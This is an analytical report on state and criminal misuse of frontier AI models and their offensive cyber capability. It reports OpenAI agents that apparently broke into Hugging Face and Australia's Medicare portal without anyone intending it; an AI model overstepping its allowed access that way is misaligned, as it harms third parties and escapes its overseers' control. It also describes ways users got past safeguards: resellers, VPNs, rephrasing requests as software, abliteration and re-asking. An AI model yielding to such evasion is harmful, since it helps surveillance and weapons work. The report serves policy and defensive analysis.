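The Iranian case closest to an attack concerns the US Navy. In a year when Iran was at war with the United States and Israel, a user whom Anthropic links to Iran used Claude to gather public information about American ships in the region and compile it into targeting handbooks. The information covered ships' movements, names of personnel from captions on published photographs, and known weaknesses in onboard equipment. Claude saved the user the work of finding and combining this information, which can be valuable in wartime because a ship's position soon goes out of date. Anthropic reports no attack that relied on the handbooks.

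More of the Iranian activity targeted Iranians. Anthropic closed 16 accounts belonging to two units that it links with high confidence to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude to build a new interface for a surveillance database and to analyse 155,216 tweets, from which it picked out 39 opposition accounts. The other unit had Claude write software for identifying social media users. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but often complied when the units asked for software to do it.

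People working in or for state propaganda bodies used three more Claude accounts to plan campaigns in several languages. Their content appeared on channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards, but it's not clear that it persuaded anybody. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that AI had produced no breakthrough in influence operations by Russia, Iran, China or Saudi Arabia.

### Weapons programmes

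The clearest attempt to build a weapon came from northern Yemen, most of which the Houthi movement, an ally of Iran, controls. Anthropic reports, without naming the movement, that a cell there was working on a guided rocket and two families of longer-range missile, one with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. The cell's members already had hardware and some expertise, and they used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software. Anthropic blocked many of their requests but not all. The cell test-fired a rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. Closing the cell's accounts won't necessarily end the project, because its members had also built a simulator that runs without Claude.

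The evidence on biological weapons is much more ambiguous. Anthropic describes five cases in which scientists in countries it declines to name got round its regional restrictions and used Claude for research on dangerous viruses or toxins. The same research could serve medicine or weapons, and the company does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. In a case involving avian influenza, its filters confined the researcher to its weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not take any of this as a sign that a biological attack is imminent.

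These cases show how hard it is to keep a determined customer out. In May 2026 Anthropic shut down a platform that was reselling Claude to virologists, some of them connected with military institutes. The operator was back within days and later programmed the service to use other companies' more permissive models for questions Claude would refuse.

### The exploit that Google found in May 2026

A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. On 11 May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed somebody had developed with AI. It worked against a popular program for administering computer systems and let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second step of a two-step login.

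Google attributed the exploit to criminals who planned to use it on many victims, and did not link them to any government. Google Threat Intelligence Group says its discovery may have prevented the attack, while SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) emphasises that the criminals made mistakes that probably hindered them. The vendor has since fixed the flaw.

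No company saw the criminals using a model. Google inferred it from the code, which had long explanatory comments, a textbook layout and an invented severity score that looked official. Google had high confidence in this inference and did not believe that the criminals had used its own model, Gemini. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence that a model wrote the code is stronger than the evidence that a model found the flaw. On the latter, Google argues that today's models are good at spotting contradictions in a program's logic, the kind of flaw involved here, whereas older automatic tools tend to look for crashes.

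The case does not show that a hostile state has used AI to obtain such exploits, though it would be surprising if criminals could do so and a state with professional hackers could not. Anthropic describes a more likely example of state-related work by a Chinese-speaking group in Changsha that included two undergraduates. Their automated research on network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. They also scouted foreign governments and collected material that matched Chinese intelligence priorities, but Anthropic does not say that the group worked for the state.

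### What AI added in each case

The last column of this table is a judgement based on the published accounts, since none of the companies measured how well each group would have done without AI.

| Actor | Model used | Task | Effect beyond what the actor could already do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 (China) | Claude, through Claude Code | Espionage against about 30 organisations | Fewer people could attack more targets at once, with familiar techniques |
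| Remote IT workers (North Korea) | Claude and other AI services | Getting and keeping jobs under false names | A larger, cheaper version of an old fraud, with less need for skilled workers |
| GTG-20006 (Russia) | Claude | Espionage, mainly against Ukraine and drone makers | Quicker replacement of malware that defenders had detected |
| Naval targeting user (Iran) | Claude | Compiling public information on US ships | Analysts' time saved; no known attack |
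| Two security units (Iran) | Claude | Building surveillance software and finding dissidents | Engineers and analysts the units would otherwise have needed |
| Weapons cell (northern Yemen) | Claude, through Claude Code | Writing guidance software | Software engineers it seems to have lacked; the known test apparently failed |
| Criminal group (no state identified) | Unknown, probably not Gemini | Finding and exploiting an unknown flaw | Possibly a new ability, though the planned attack seems not to have succeeded |

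AI mostly replaced labour, which could matter more to a poor state than to a rich one. Russia and China have plenty of trained hackers and engineers, so a model saves them time, while a small weapons cell may not be able to hire a guidance engineer at any price.

### What the companies cannot see

Anthropic admits that it sees only what people do with Claude, and that it can't follow a propaganda campaign after it goes live. It therefore can't say much about what the users could do before using Claude, or how much damage they did afterwards. For its September 2026 report, it chose the most notable and novel cases it had found. These are worse than typical misuse, but the report also leaves out everyone the company failed to catch, so the true total could be much larger.

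The companies often don't know who their users are. People in countries where Claude is unavailable reach it through VPNs, false identities, stolen accounts and resellers who serve many customers at once. Investigators have to infer who they are from their language, their targets and details they reveal by accident. Anthropic had only low confidence that one man recruiting informants among Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security. It judged a Russian team building software for attack drones to be freelancers, and could not verify their claim that the defence ministry funded them. It has also warned that skill is no longer a guide to who is behind an attack, because AI lets individuals do work that once suggested a government was responsible.

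Models that run on the user's own machines are a bigger gap, because the developer can't see the prompts or close an account. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards on behalf of the state intelligence service. The finished system runs entirely on local models, so banning the consultant did not stop it. A Chinese military researcher connected his targeting software, whose default scenario listed 12 sites in Taiwan, to a model on an internal network. Anthropic learned of both cases only because the users had also asked Claude for help. A state that used only downloaded models would not appear in these reports, and defenders would have to look for traces of AI use in the attacks themselves, as Google did in May.

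The complaint about verification continued after Anthropic's September 2026 report, when one user on X wrote that the company was saying "more stuff that cannot be verified", according to The National. That is less fair to this report than it would have been to the one on GTG-1002, because Anthropic published technical traces for many of the later cases that other defenders can look for, and outsiders had independently described some of the same operations. But most of the underlying conversations remain private, and readers can't know what the company left out.

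### Break-ins by allied laboratories' own agents

Two of the most alarming AI break-ins of 2026 involved no hostile state. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face and broke into Australia's Medicare portal, the Australian incident that Kanishka Narayan cited. Some people conclude that domestic AI is a more immediate danger than hostile states.

There are good reasons for this view. Leading developers have the most capable models before anyone else, and they run them in large numbers. In the espionage cases, people picked the targets and usually approved the important steps, whereas nobody had meant OpenAI's agents to attack a government website. These accidents are also easier to prevent, because the United States and its allies can legally require the companies to isolate their agents properly, without needing a treaty with a state like North Korea.

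But comparing recent incidents misses some differences between accidental intrusions by AI agents and attacks by states. A developer that discovers its agent in somebody else's database has good reason to stop it and tell the victim, whereas a spy agency will hide, keep its access for years and use what it steals. Accidents are also more likely to become public, because the developer can examine its own agent's records while a state tries to leave none. Finding more accidents than attacks in the public record is therefore weak evidence that accidents are more common.

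The accidents should also worry anyone concerned about rogue states. If a model can break into a well-known technology company when nobody wants it to, a hostile government with the same model could presumably do at least as much on purpose. This makes the consequences of acquisition look worse. The accidents are evidence about its likelihood only because a laboratory that loses control of its agents may also be bad at protecting its weights.

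### Use, with little evidence of acquisition

The cases leave little doubt that people working for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea use AI in espionage, fraud, surveillance or military work. Some attributions may be wrong, but several companies have reported such use over more than two years, and the general finding would be false only if they had made a great many separate mistakes.

There is much less evidence that hostile states have acquired frontier models, and none of these reports describes a state holding stolen frontier weights. One Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen routes to a pre-release Claude model, and Anthropic says that all of them failed. The models running locally in Mali and China were acquired in some sense, but Anthropic does not identify them, and writing a dossier on a telephone number does not require a model near the frontier. Apart from one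 distillation campaign, Anthropic found none of this misuse on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Most of the record therefore concerns states' use of weaker models that a supplier could still switch off.

The only new evidence in these cases about China's AI development is the accusation that seven of its laboratories have been distilling Claude. The cases contain almost no evidence of AI development by the other states. The closest example is the Russian drone team, which trained a small program to recognise targets in video, a task that thousands of engineers around the world could do with a rented computer.

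These states may lack good models of their own, especially North Korea and Iran, but the trouble they took to reach American ones doesn't prove it. Users in China, which has good models, went to the same trouble, perhaps because Claude was better at the job or because their activity was harder to spot among that of millions of ordinary customers. Anthropic would also never have counted a group that was content with a downloaded model, since that group had no reason to open an account.

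## Tests of offensive capability and of how far other models trail

When a state runs a downloaded model in private, the developer cannot observe or report what the state does with it. But anyone else can download the same model and test what it can do, and governments and security firms now run such tests on new models. Their results help show how much a frontier model adds to an attacker's abilities and how soon others have an equally good model.

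### AISI's simulated company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the hacking abilities of frontier models since 2023. Many of its tests are short exercises in a single skill, such as taking a program apart to find its weak point, and range from beginner to expert level. In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model then on restricted release, succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025.

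A real break-in takes dozens of steps across several machines, and an attacker who fails at one step may get no further. To test whether a model can complete such an attack, AISI built a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) called "The Last Ones". It has about 20 machines in four sub-networks, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and works without human help, using at most 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write).

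Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. The Decoder reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 runs in April and that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 in May. In the same round of tests, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10. The later version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 runs.

Ten runs is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as wide as three against six in about a quarter of such comparisons. The wider trend is clearer. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that by July, four publicly released closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the weights private) had completed "The Last Ones". CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and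 Innovation, is the part of NIST that tests AI models for the US government.

"The Last Ones" is much easier to attack than a well-run company's network. It has no defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers also built in a route through the network, so the model has to find the route but can be sure that one exists. Completing the test shows that a model can take over a small, weakly defended network once it is inside.

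AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that they succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks. The longest of these would take a person only 12 hours, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, so AISI could no longer find the point at which the models would start to fail.

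### A harder range without a planted route

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that two OpenAI models released that year solved it in every run they completed.

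The range imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research systems are separate, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on the machines looks for signs of attack. AISI did not plant a route through it and told the models only that they had to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password for the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models behave this way on its earlier ranges.

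| Model | Results published | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight, Chinese) | July 2026 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
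| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy was still easier to attack than AISI intended. Nobody responded to the alerts from its security software. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router settings also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's admission that the models had in effect started "from a position of assumed compromise". The test is therefore strong evidence of what these models can do once inside a network, but it shows almost nothing about whether they can break into one.

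Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. He did not think the result proved that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

### What a model adds to its user

All these tests measure what a model can do alone. Researchers use the term uplift for what a model adds to a particular attacker's abilities. Measuring it requires comparing similar people working with and without the model, which AISI did not do for Zero Energy. For someone with no hacking skill, the uplift is roughly everything the model can do unaided. An experienced Russian or North Korean team would mostly save labour, as in the espionage cases. It might save a great deal, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy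 took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Models have improved more at some parts of an attack than at others. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, compares that model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 85% to 100% on exercises in finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% on evading detection. A spy who wants to stay in a ministry's systems for a year needs above all to avoid detection. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. These findings are compatible with AISI's result, because Zero Energy was a carefully configured network with nobody on watch.

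OpenAI reserves its highest cyber rating, Critical, for models that can attack hardened targets without human help, either by producing exploits for many critical systems or by devising whole attacks when given a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model qualified, and in September it gave Astra the rating. Developers have a commercial reason to play down such dangers, so OpenAI's caution deserves some weight, though warning that a model is dangerous can also promote it as powerful.

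### A laboratory trial with novices

In biology, researchers have directly measured how much AI models help novices. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Between June and August 2025, both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together stood in for reverse genetics, the method of producing a virus from its genetic code. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know which group each participant was in.

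The main outcome was completion of the whole workflow, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the other group (6.6%) achieved. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect on this outcome. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a considerable help).

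The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices the skills of a virologist. Those models answered long written biology questions well but were far worse than experts at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed, so high scores on written tests were a poor guide to practical help. The trial is much weaker evidence about today's models, which are more than a year newer, and no comparable trial of them seems to have appeared.

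The trial is better evidence about the danger from a lone amateur than about the danger from Iran or North Korea. Its participants do not represent the trained scientists a government could employ to make a biological weapon, who may gain less from a model because they already know the basics, or more because they can tell good advice from bad. The trial also did not cover the later stages of a weapons programme, such as producing an agent in quantity and keeping it stable.

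### How researchers measure capability lag

To measure how far an open-weight model trails closed ones, researchers give it the same tests as earlier closed models, find the closed model with the most similar results, and count the months between the two release dates. In 2025, CAISI found that China's DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40% on a set of hacking exercises on which GPT-5 scored 74%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. That gap is wide, but researchers cannot convert it into months without finding an earlier closed model that scored about 40%.

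AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, trail the frontier by four to seven months. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the longer ranges, it matched only Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. The lag was six to ten months for most of 2025.

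CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gave a similar figure for hacking but estimated that the model was further behind in general ability. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index, found an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch AI, estimated a longer lag on cyber tests alone for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model.

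| Open-weight model | Tester and subject | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, cyber ranges | almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, general ability | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, cyber | 6–7 months |
| Best open-weight models since January 2026 | Epoch AI, general ability | 4 months on average |

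CAISI's figures suggest that Chinese open-weight models are closer to the frontier in hacking than in general capability, and Epoch AI's suggest the opposite. The figures cover different models and come from different tests, so neither pattern is well established. Both put the lag at months, and this matters more for policy than whether it is four months or seven, because a three-year plan to prepare hospitals would be too slow in either case.

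These lags also apply only on the day the open model is released. The gap then widens until the next open release, because closed models improve while the open model stays the same. The lags are counted from the closed model's release, although its developer will have had it for some time before that.

### Did the April level become downloadable?

Mythos Preview reached a new level of hacking ability in April 2026. If open models trailed it by four to seven months, as AISI estimated, anyone should have been able to download a comparable model at some point between August and November 2026. But AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

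The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. In the joint test by AISI and CAISI, it completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, so closed models were no longer the only ones to have done so. On average, though, it reached only step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

Kimi K3 was further behind at writing exploits. ExploitBench tests this with a public set of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The most serious outcome is making the victim's machine run any code the attacker likes. The best American models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

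GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, comes closer to Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on the same Chrome flaws, it produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. That difference is too small to be meaningful. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open weights are dangerous, but NIST, a US agency, reached a similar view. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and put it about four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

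Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag suggests otherwise. Counted back from August, that lag would put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. Irregular's tests of longer attacks also produced mixed results. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result the firm has recorded for an open-weight model, but GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate, non-identical test.

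The forecast came true for one important skill and only partly for the rest. By August, anyone could download a model about as good as Mythos Preview at turning known browser flaws into exploits. The evidence on taking over a whole network is one success in ten attempts by Kimi K3, which is too little to show that open models had caught up with the April level. Even so, these results weaken the hope that restricting Mythos Preview would keep its abilities scarce for long.

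Haigh uses a lag of four to six months and expects open models with hacking abilities comparable to those of the Astra models during 2027. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so AISI's full range of four to seven months would put comparable open models between January and April 2027. This projection is based on a short history, and Chinese developers could slow down or decide not to publish their strongest models.

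### From lag to threat

Test scores alone don't establish how dangerous a state becomes when it can download a model that scores as well as the frontier models of four months ago. Some factors that the scores don't measure make the threat smaller than the scores would indicate, and others make it larger.

The scores may be inflated, because developers can tune a model to do well on particular tests, and a model may already have seen the answers in training. Irregular gave GLM-5.3 open-source programs with deliberately added flaws and asked it to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that researchers examined. A model that has memorised the original program can find an added flaw by spotting what has changed, but this does not help it find flaws that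 were already in the original. In other tests, GLM-5.3 reproduced memorised code even when Irregular explicitly forbade it.

Memory cannot explain all of the results, however. Irregular saw closed models rely on it too, so it may raise all the scores without changing the lag much. Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for previously unknown flaws, which it could not have memorised from its training data. In one session it found several in a browser's code and combined them into an attack that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. But skilled people were working with the model, and a novice might not have got as far.

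Open-weight models are more dangerous than their scores suggest because their safeguards are easy to remove. One method, called abliteration, suppresses the internal activity that leads a model to refuse requests. Anthropic found that it weakened GLM-5.3's safeguards while leaving most of the model's other abilities intact. Often an attacker doesn't need to remove the safeguards. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and AISI got round DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

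Testers usually switch off a closed model's safeguards to measure the most it can do. The public gets a more restricted version, and the developer monitors how people use it. For a hostile user, the fair comparison is therefore between an open model without limits and a closed model with them. For such a user, open models may lag by less than four months, and for some requests they may already be more useful.

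Price is unlikely to deter a state. AISI put the cost of a full-length attempt at "The Last Ones" at about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although a state running a model itself would need its own chips.

Operational skill is a more serious limit. An attacker has to get into the network, avoid detection and know what to do with the results, and AISI lists the first two among the barriers that its ranges leave out. This favours states that already have hackers, such as Russia and North Korea, which can supply the missing skills and let the model do the routine work. A government with no experienced hacking unit would improve more from its starting point with the same model, but would probably still achieve less.

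If defenders fix most of the flaws between April and August, a downloaded copy of an April model is also less useful in August than the original was in April. How much this helps depends on whether AI improves defence as quickly as attack.

### Whether attack or defence gains more

Defenders usually get the strongest models first. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and shared it with large companies, the makers of widely used software could search their own products for vulnerabilities before attackers had a similar model. Software makers have the source code, which outsiders often lack, and a single fix protects everyone who installs it. Governments can use AI this way too, as British pilot schemes did when they found and helped to fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities.

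Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* contrasts his view with that of Papadatos, director of the AI-risk organisation SaferAI, who thinks Delangue overstates his case. Papadatos points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

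His argument is about how long fixes take to arrive. A software company may correct a flaw in a day, but its customers stay exposed until they install the fix, and attackers can study the published fix to learn where to look. In another of Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash was given public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and a second known flaw, and combined them into a working exploit. This took the model eight hours, required 20 minutes of a person's attention and cost $20.40. Haigh now advises organisations to install fixes within hours instead of days, and to replace or disconnect internet-facing equipment that they cannot patch or monitor. The advice is sound, but many organisations have never come close to following it.

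Delangue and Papadatos seem to be thinking of different victims. A browser maker with its own security staff and early access to the best models may well become harder to attack. Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which fits this. But a hospital with old equipment and two IT staff gains little from a model it has no time to use. So for the next year or two, AI probably favours the attacker wherever fixes are slow. This advantage matters most to states that want to cause disruption or steal money, since they can choose the weakest victims, unlike a state that wants the secrets of one well-defended ministry.

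That judgement rests on little evidence, because AISI's ranges have no human or AI defenders responding to the attack. An alert team might have caught the Astra models early in their median runs of 15 and 43 hours, or might have responded too slowly to matter. AISI plans to improve the separation between parts of Zero Energy and to test models that start from both outside and inside the network. This will show more about how models get in, but a range would need defenders with AI tools before it could show whether attackers or defenders gain more.

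## What it would take to train, copy or steal a frontier model

Tests show what the strongest models can do for whoever controls them. Whether an isolated state could control one depends partly on whether it has the chips and electricity to train it, and both requirements can be estimated from the size of the training run.

### The training sum

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can in theory do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In a long training run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so a reasonable estimate is 40% of that maximum, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

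At that speed, a single chip would need 1.25 × 10¹² seconds, or about 40,000 years. To finish in a hundred days, or 8.64 million seconds, a state would need about 145,000 chips. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, so all of them together would draw about 200 megawatts. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost more than $4 billion.

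| Training run | Operations | H100 chips for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 200 MW |
| Same level, one year later | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 48,000 | 68 MW |
| Same level, two years later | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 16,000 | 23 MW |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5,800 | 8 MW |

The last row is for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND independently put the model's training at thousands of chip-years and cited a reported cost of $78 million. The calculation for that row gives about 1,600 chip-years on H100s, or 5,000 on the slower A100s that were common when OpenAI trained the model, which roughly agrees with RAND's estimate.

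The second and third rows assume that the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls threefold a year as developers find better methods. The usual source for this rate is Epoch AI's study of language models up to 2023, which estimated that the requirement halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Over two years, that range puts the number of chips needed between 5,000 and 44,000, instead of at 16,000.

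A state with few chips might not get the full compute saving from better training methods either. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that several of the most important improvements in training methods give different benefits at small and large scale. A method that saves a lot of compute in a very large run may save much less in a small one.

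The calculation also covers only the final run. Developers carry out many experiments beforehand, and Epoch AI estimated that these used most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, with less going to training the models it released. A state could run fewer experiments by copying published methods, but some of its runs would still fail, and its engineers might not reach 40% of the chips' maximum speed. If it spread the final run over 300 days, it would need a third as many chips, but the model would be more out of date when it was finished.

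No reliable public estimates exist of the compute used to train the leading closed models of 2026, because their developers don't disclose it. The calculation therefore gives the cost of matching a leading model of mid-2025. Mythos Preview, the model that alarmed governments in April 2026, may have taken considerably more compute to train.

### Chips, people and electricity in the three countries

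Russia is the best equipped to train a frontier model. In 2021 the internet company Yandex announced three supercomputers with about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips between them. If Yandex used all three for nothing else, a training run the size of GPT-4's would take about 16 months. The state-controlled bank Sber had a smaller cluster of the same chips. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in 2022. Intermediaries have brought in more chips since then, but outsiders don't know how many.

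Russian companies can train large models. In November 2025, Sber published the weights of GigaChat 3 Ultra, a model with 702 billion parameters, and said it had trained the model from scratch. Yandex, however, said it built YandexGPT 5 Pro from Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model. Starting from an existing model saves money, and the isolated states would probably do the same.

Russia's shortage of skilled people may be harder to fix than its shortage of chips. Its digital minister said that about 100,000 IT specialists left the country in 2022. Two years later, Yandex's former parent company sold its Russian business and kept an AI cloud company, Nebius, abroad, along with more than a thousand staff. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have skills relevant to frontier AI development. Russia still has excellent mathematicians and programmers, but few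 of them have run tens of thousands of chips as one machine.

Iran has good technical universities, but many of their best graduates emigrate. There is no public evidence that Iran has a large AI cluster. Simorgh, the supercomputer it unveiled in 2021, had a reported speed of 0.56 petaflops, which about a dozen H100s could match on the same kind of calculation. Electricity is not what stops Iran from training a model, despite serious power cuts in summer. President Rouhani said in 2021 that unlicensed cryptocurrency miners were using around 2,000 megawatts, ten times the power required in the Grok 4 calculation.

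North Korea has the least electricity, generating about 25 terawatt-hours a year by South Korean estimates. A 200-megawatt data centre would take 7% of its average output, but the country could supply 8 megawatts for a GPT-4-sized run without much trouble. It could also pay for the chips if anybody would sell them. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, enough for 50,000 H100s at the assumed price. North Korean scientists publish some research on machine learning, but nothing suggests that the country has thousands of advanced chips.

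None of the three countries can make such chips. Russia's main chipmaker uses processes that leading factories introduced about two decades ago. All three therefore depend on smugglers, who have moved restricted chips into China on a large scale and could presumably get several thousand into Russia or Iran. Getting 145,000 there, along with the specialised networking that connects them, would be much harder.

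The best argument against dismissing these countries is that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, in under two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The figure leaves out earlier experiments and doesn't account for the team's exceptional skill. Scher also cites Barnett's finding that developers had worked out about half of the new methods in V3 and Meta's Llama 3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. So a small national laboratory can do useful research, though many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and finding out which will fail takes far more chips. Russia could probably train a model as good as the leading ones of 2023 or 2024 if it made this a priority. Iran might manage it in a few years with smuggled chips, and North Korea would find it very hard, but none of the three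 could match the leading models of 2026.

### Renting chips abroad

A state that can't import chips may be able to rent them abroad. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives and trained a model there on about 300 rented servers. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips, more than DeepSeek used for V3. The engineers' employer needed no import licence because the chips never entered China.

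At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, a GPT-4-sized training run on rented H100s would cost about $40 million, which any of the three governments could afford. US sanctions bar American cloud companies from knowingly selling to North Korea or Iran, so those governments would need a front company in a third country and a provider that didn't check its customers closely. Russian companies would find this easier because they have wider business ties abroad.

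However, renting on this scale is conspicuous. A provider with 5,800 linked chips to rent out for three months has only a few possible customers, and will probably want to know who they are before signing a contract. It can also see how heavily the customer uses the chips, even if it can't see what they are computing, and can switch them off during the run. A run the size of Grok 4's would be almost impossible to hide, because very few sites have 145,000 chips, and their owners have large customers of their own.

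Smaller rentals are much harder to notice because thousands of ordinary businesses rent a few dozen chips. That many can't train a frontier model, but they can run one or adapt it to a new purpose.

### Running a downloaded model

A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 chips can hold the model, and two standard servers with 16 chips in total can run it. The servers would draw about 22 kilowatts and cost roughly half a million dollars. The model would fit on one server if it were compressed to half its size, though it would lose some quality. Training Grok 4 within a hundred days took about 9,000 times as many chips as running such a model does.

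Sixteen chips can answer many requests at once, but a hacking unit that wanted hundreds of copies working day and night might need dozens of servers. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, has observed that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where a government may be able to reach them through the law. Legal action is of little help against a state that owns the data centre.

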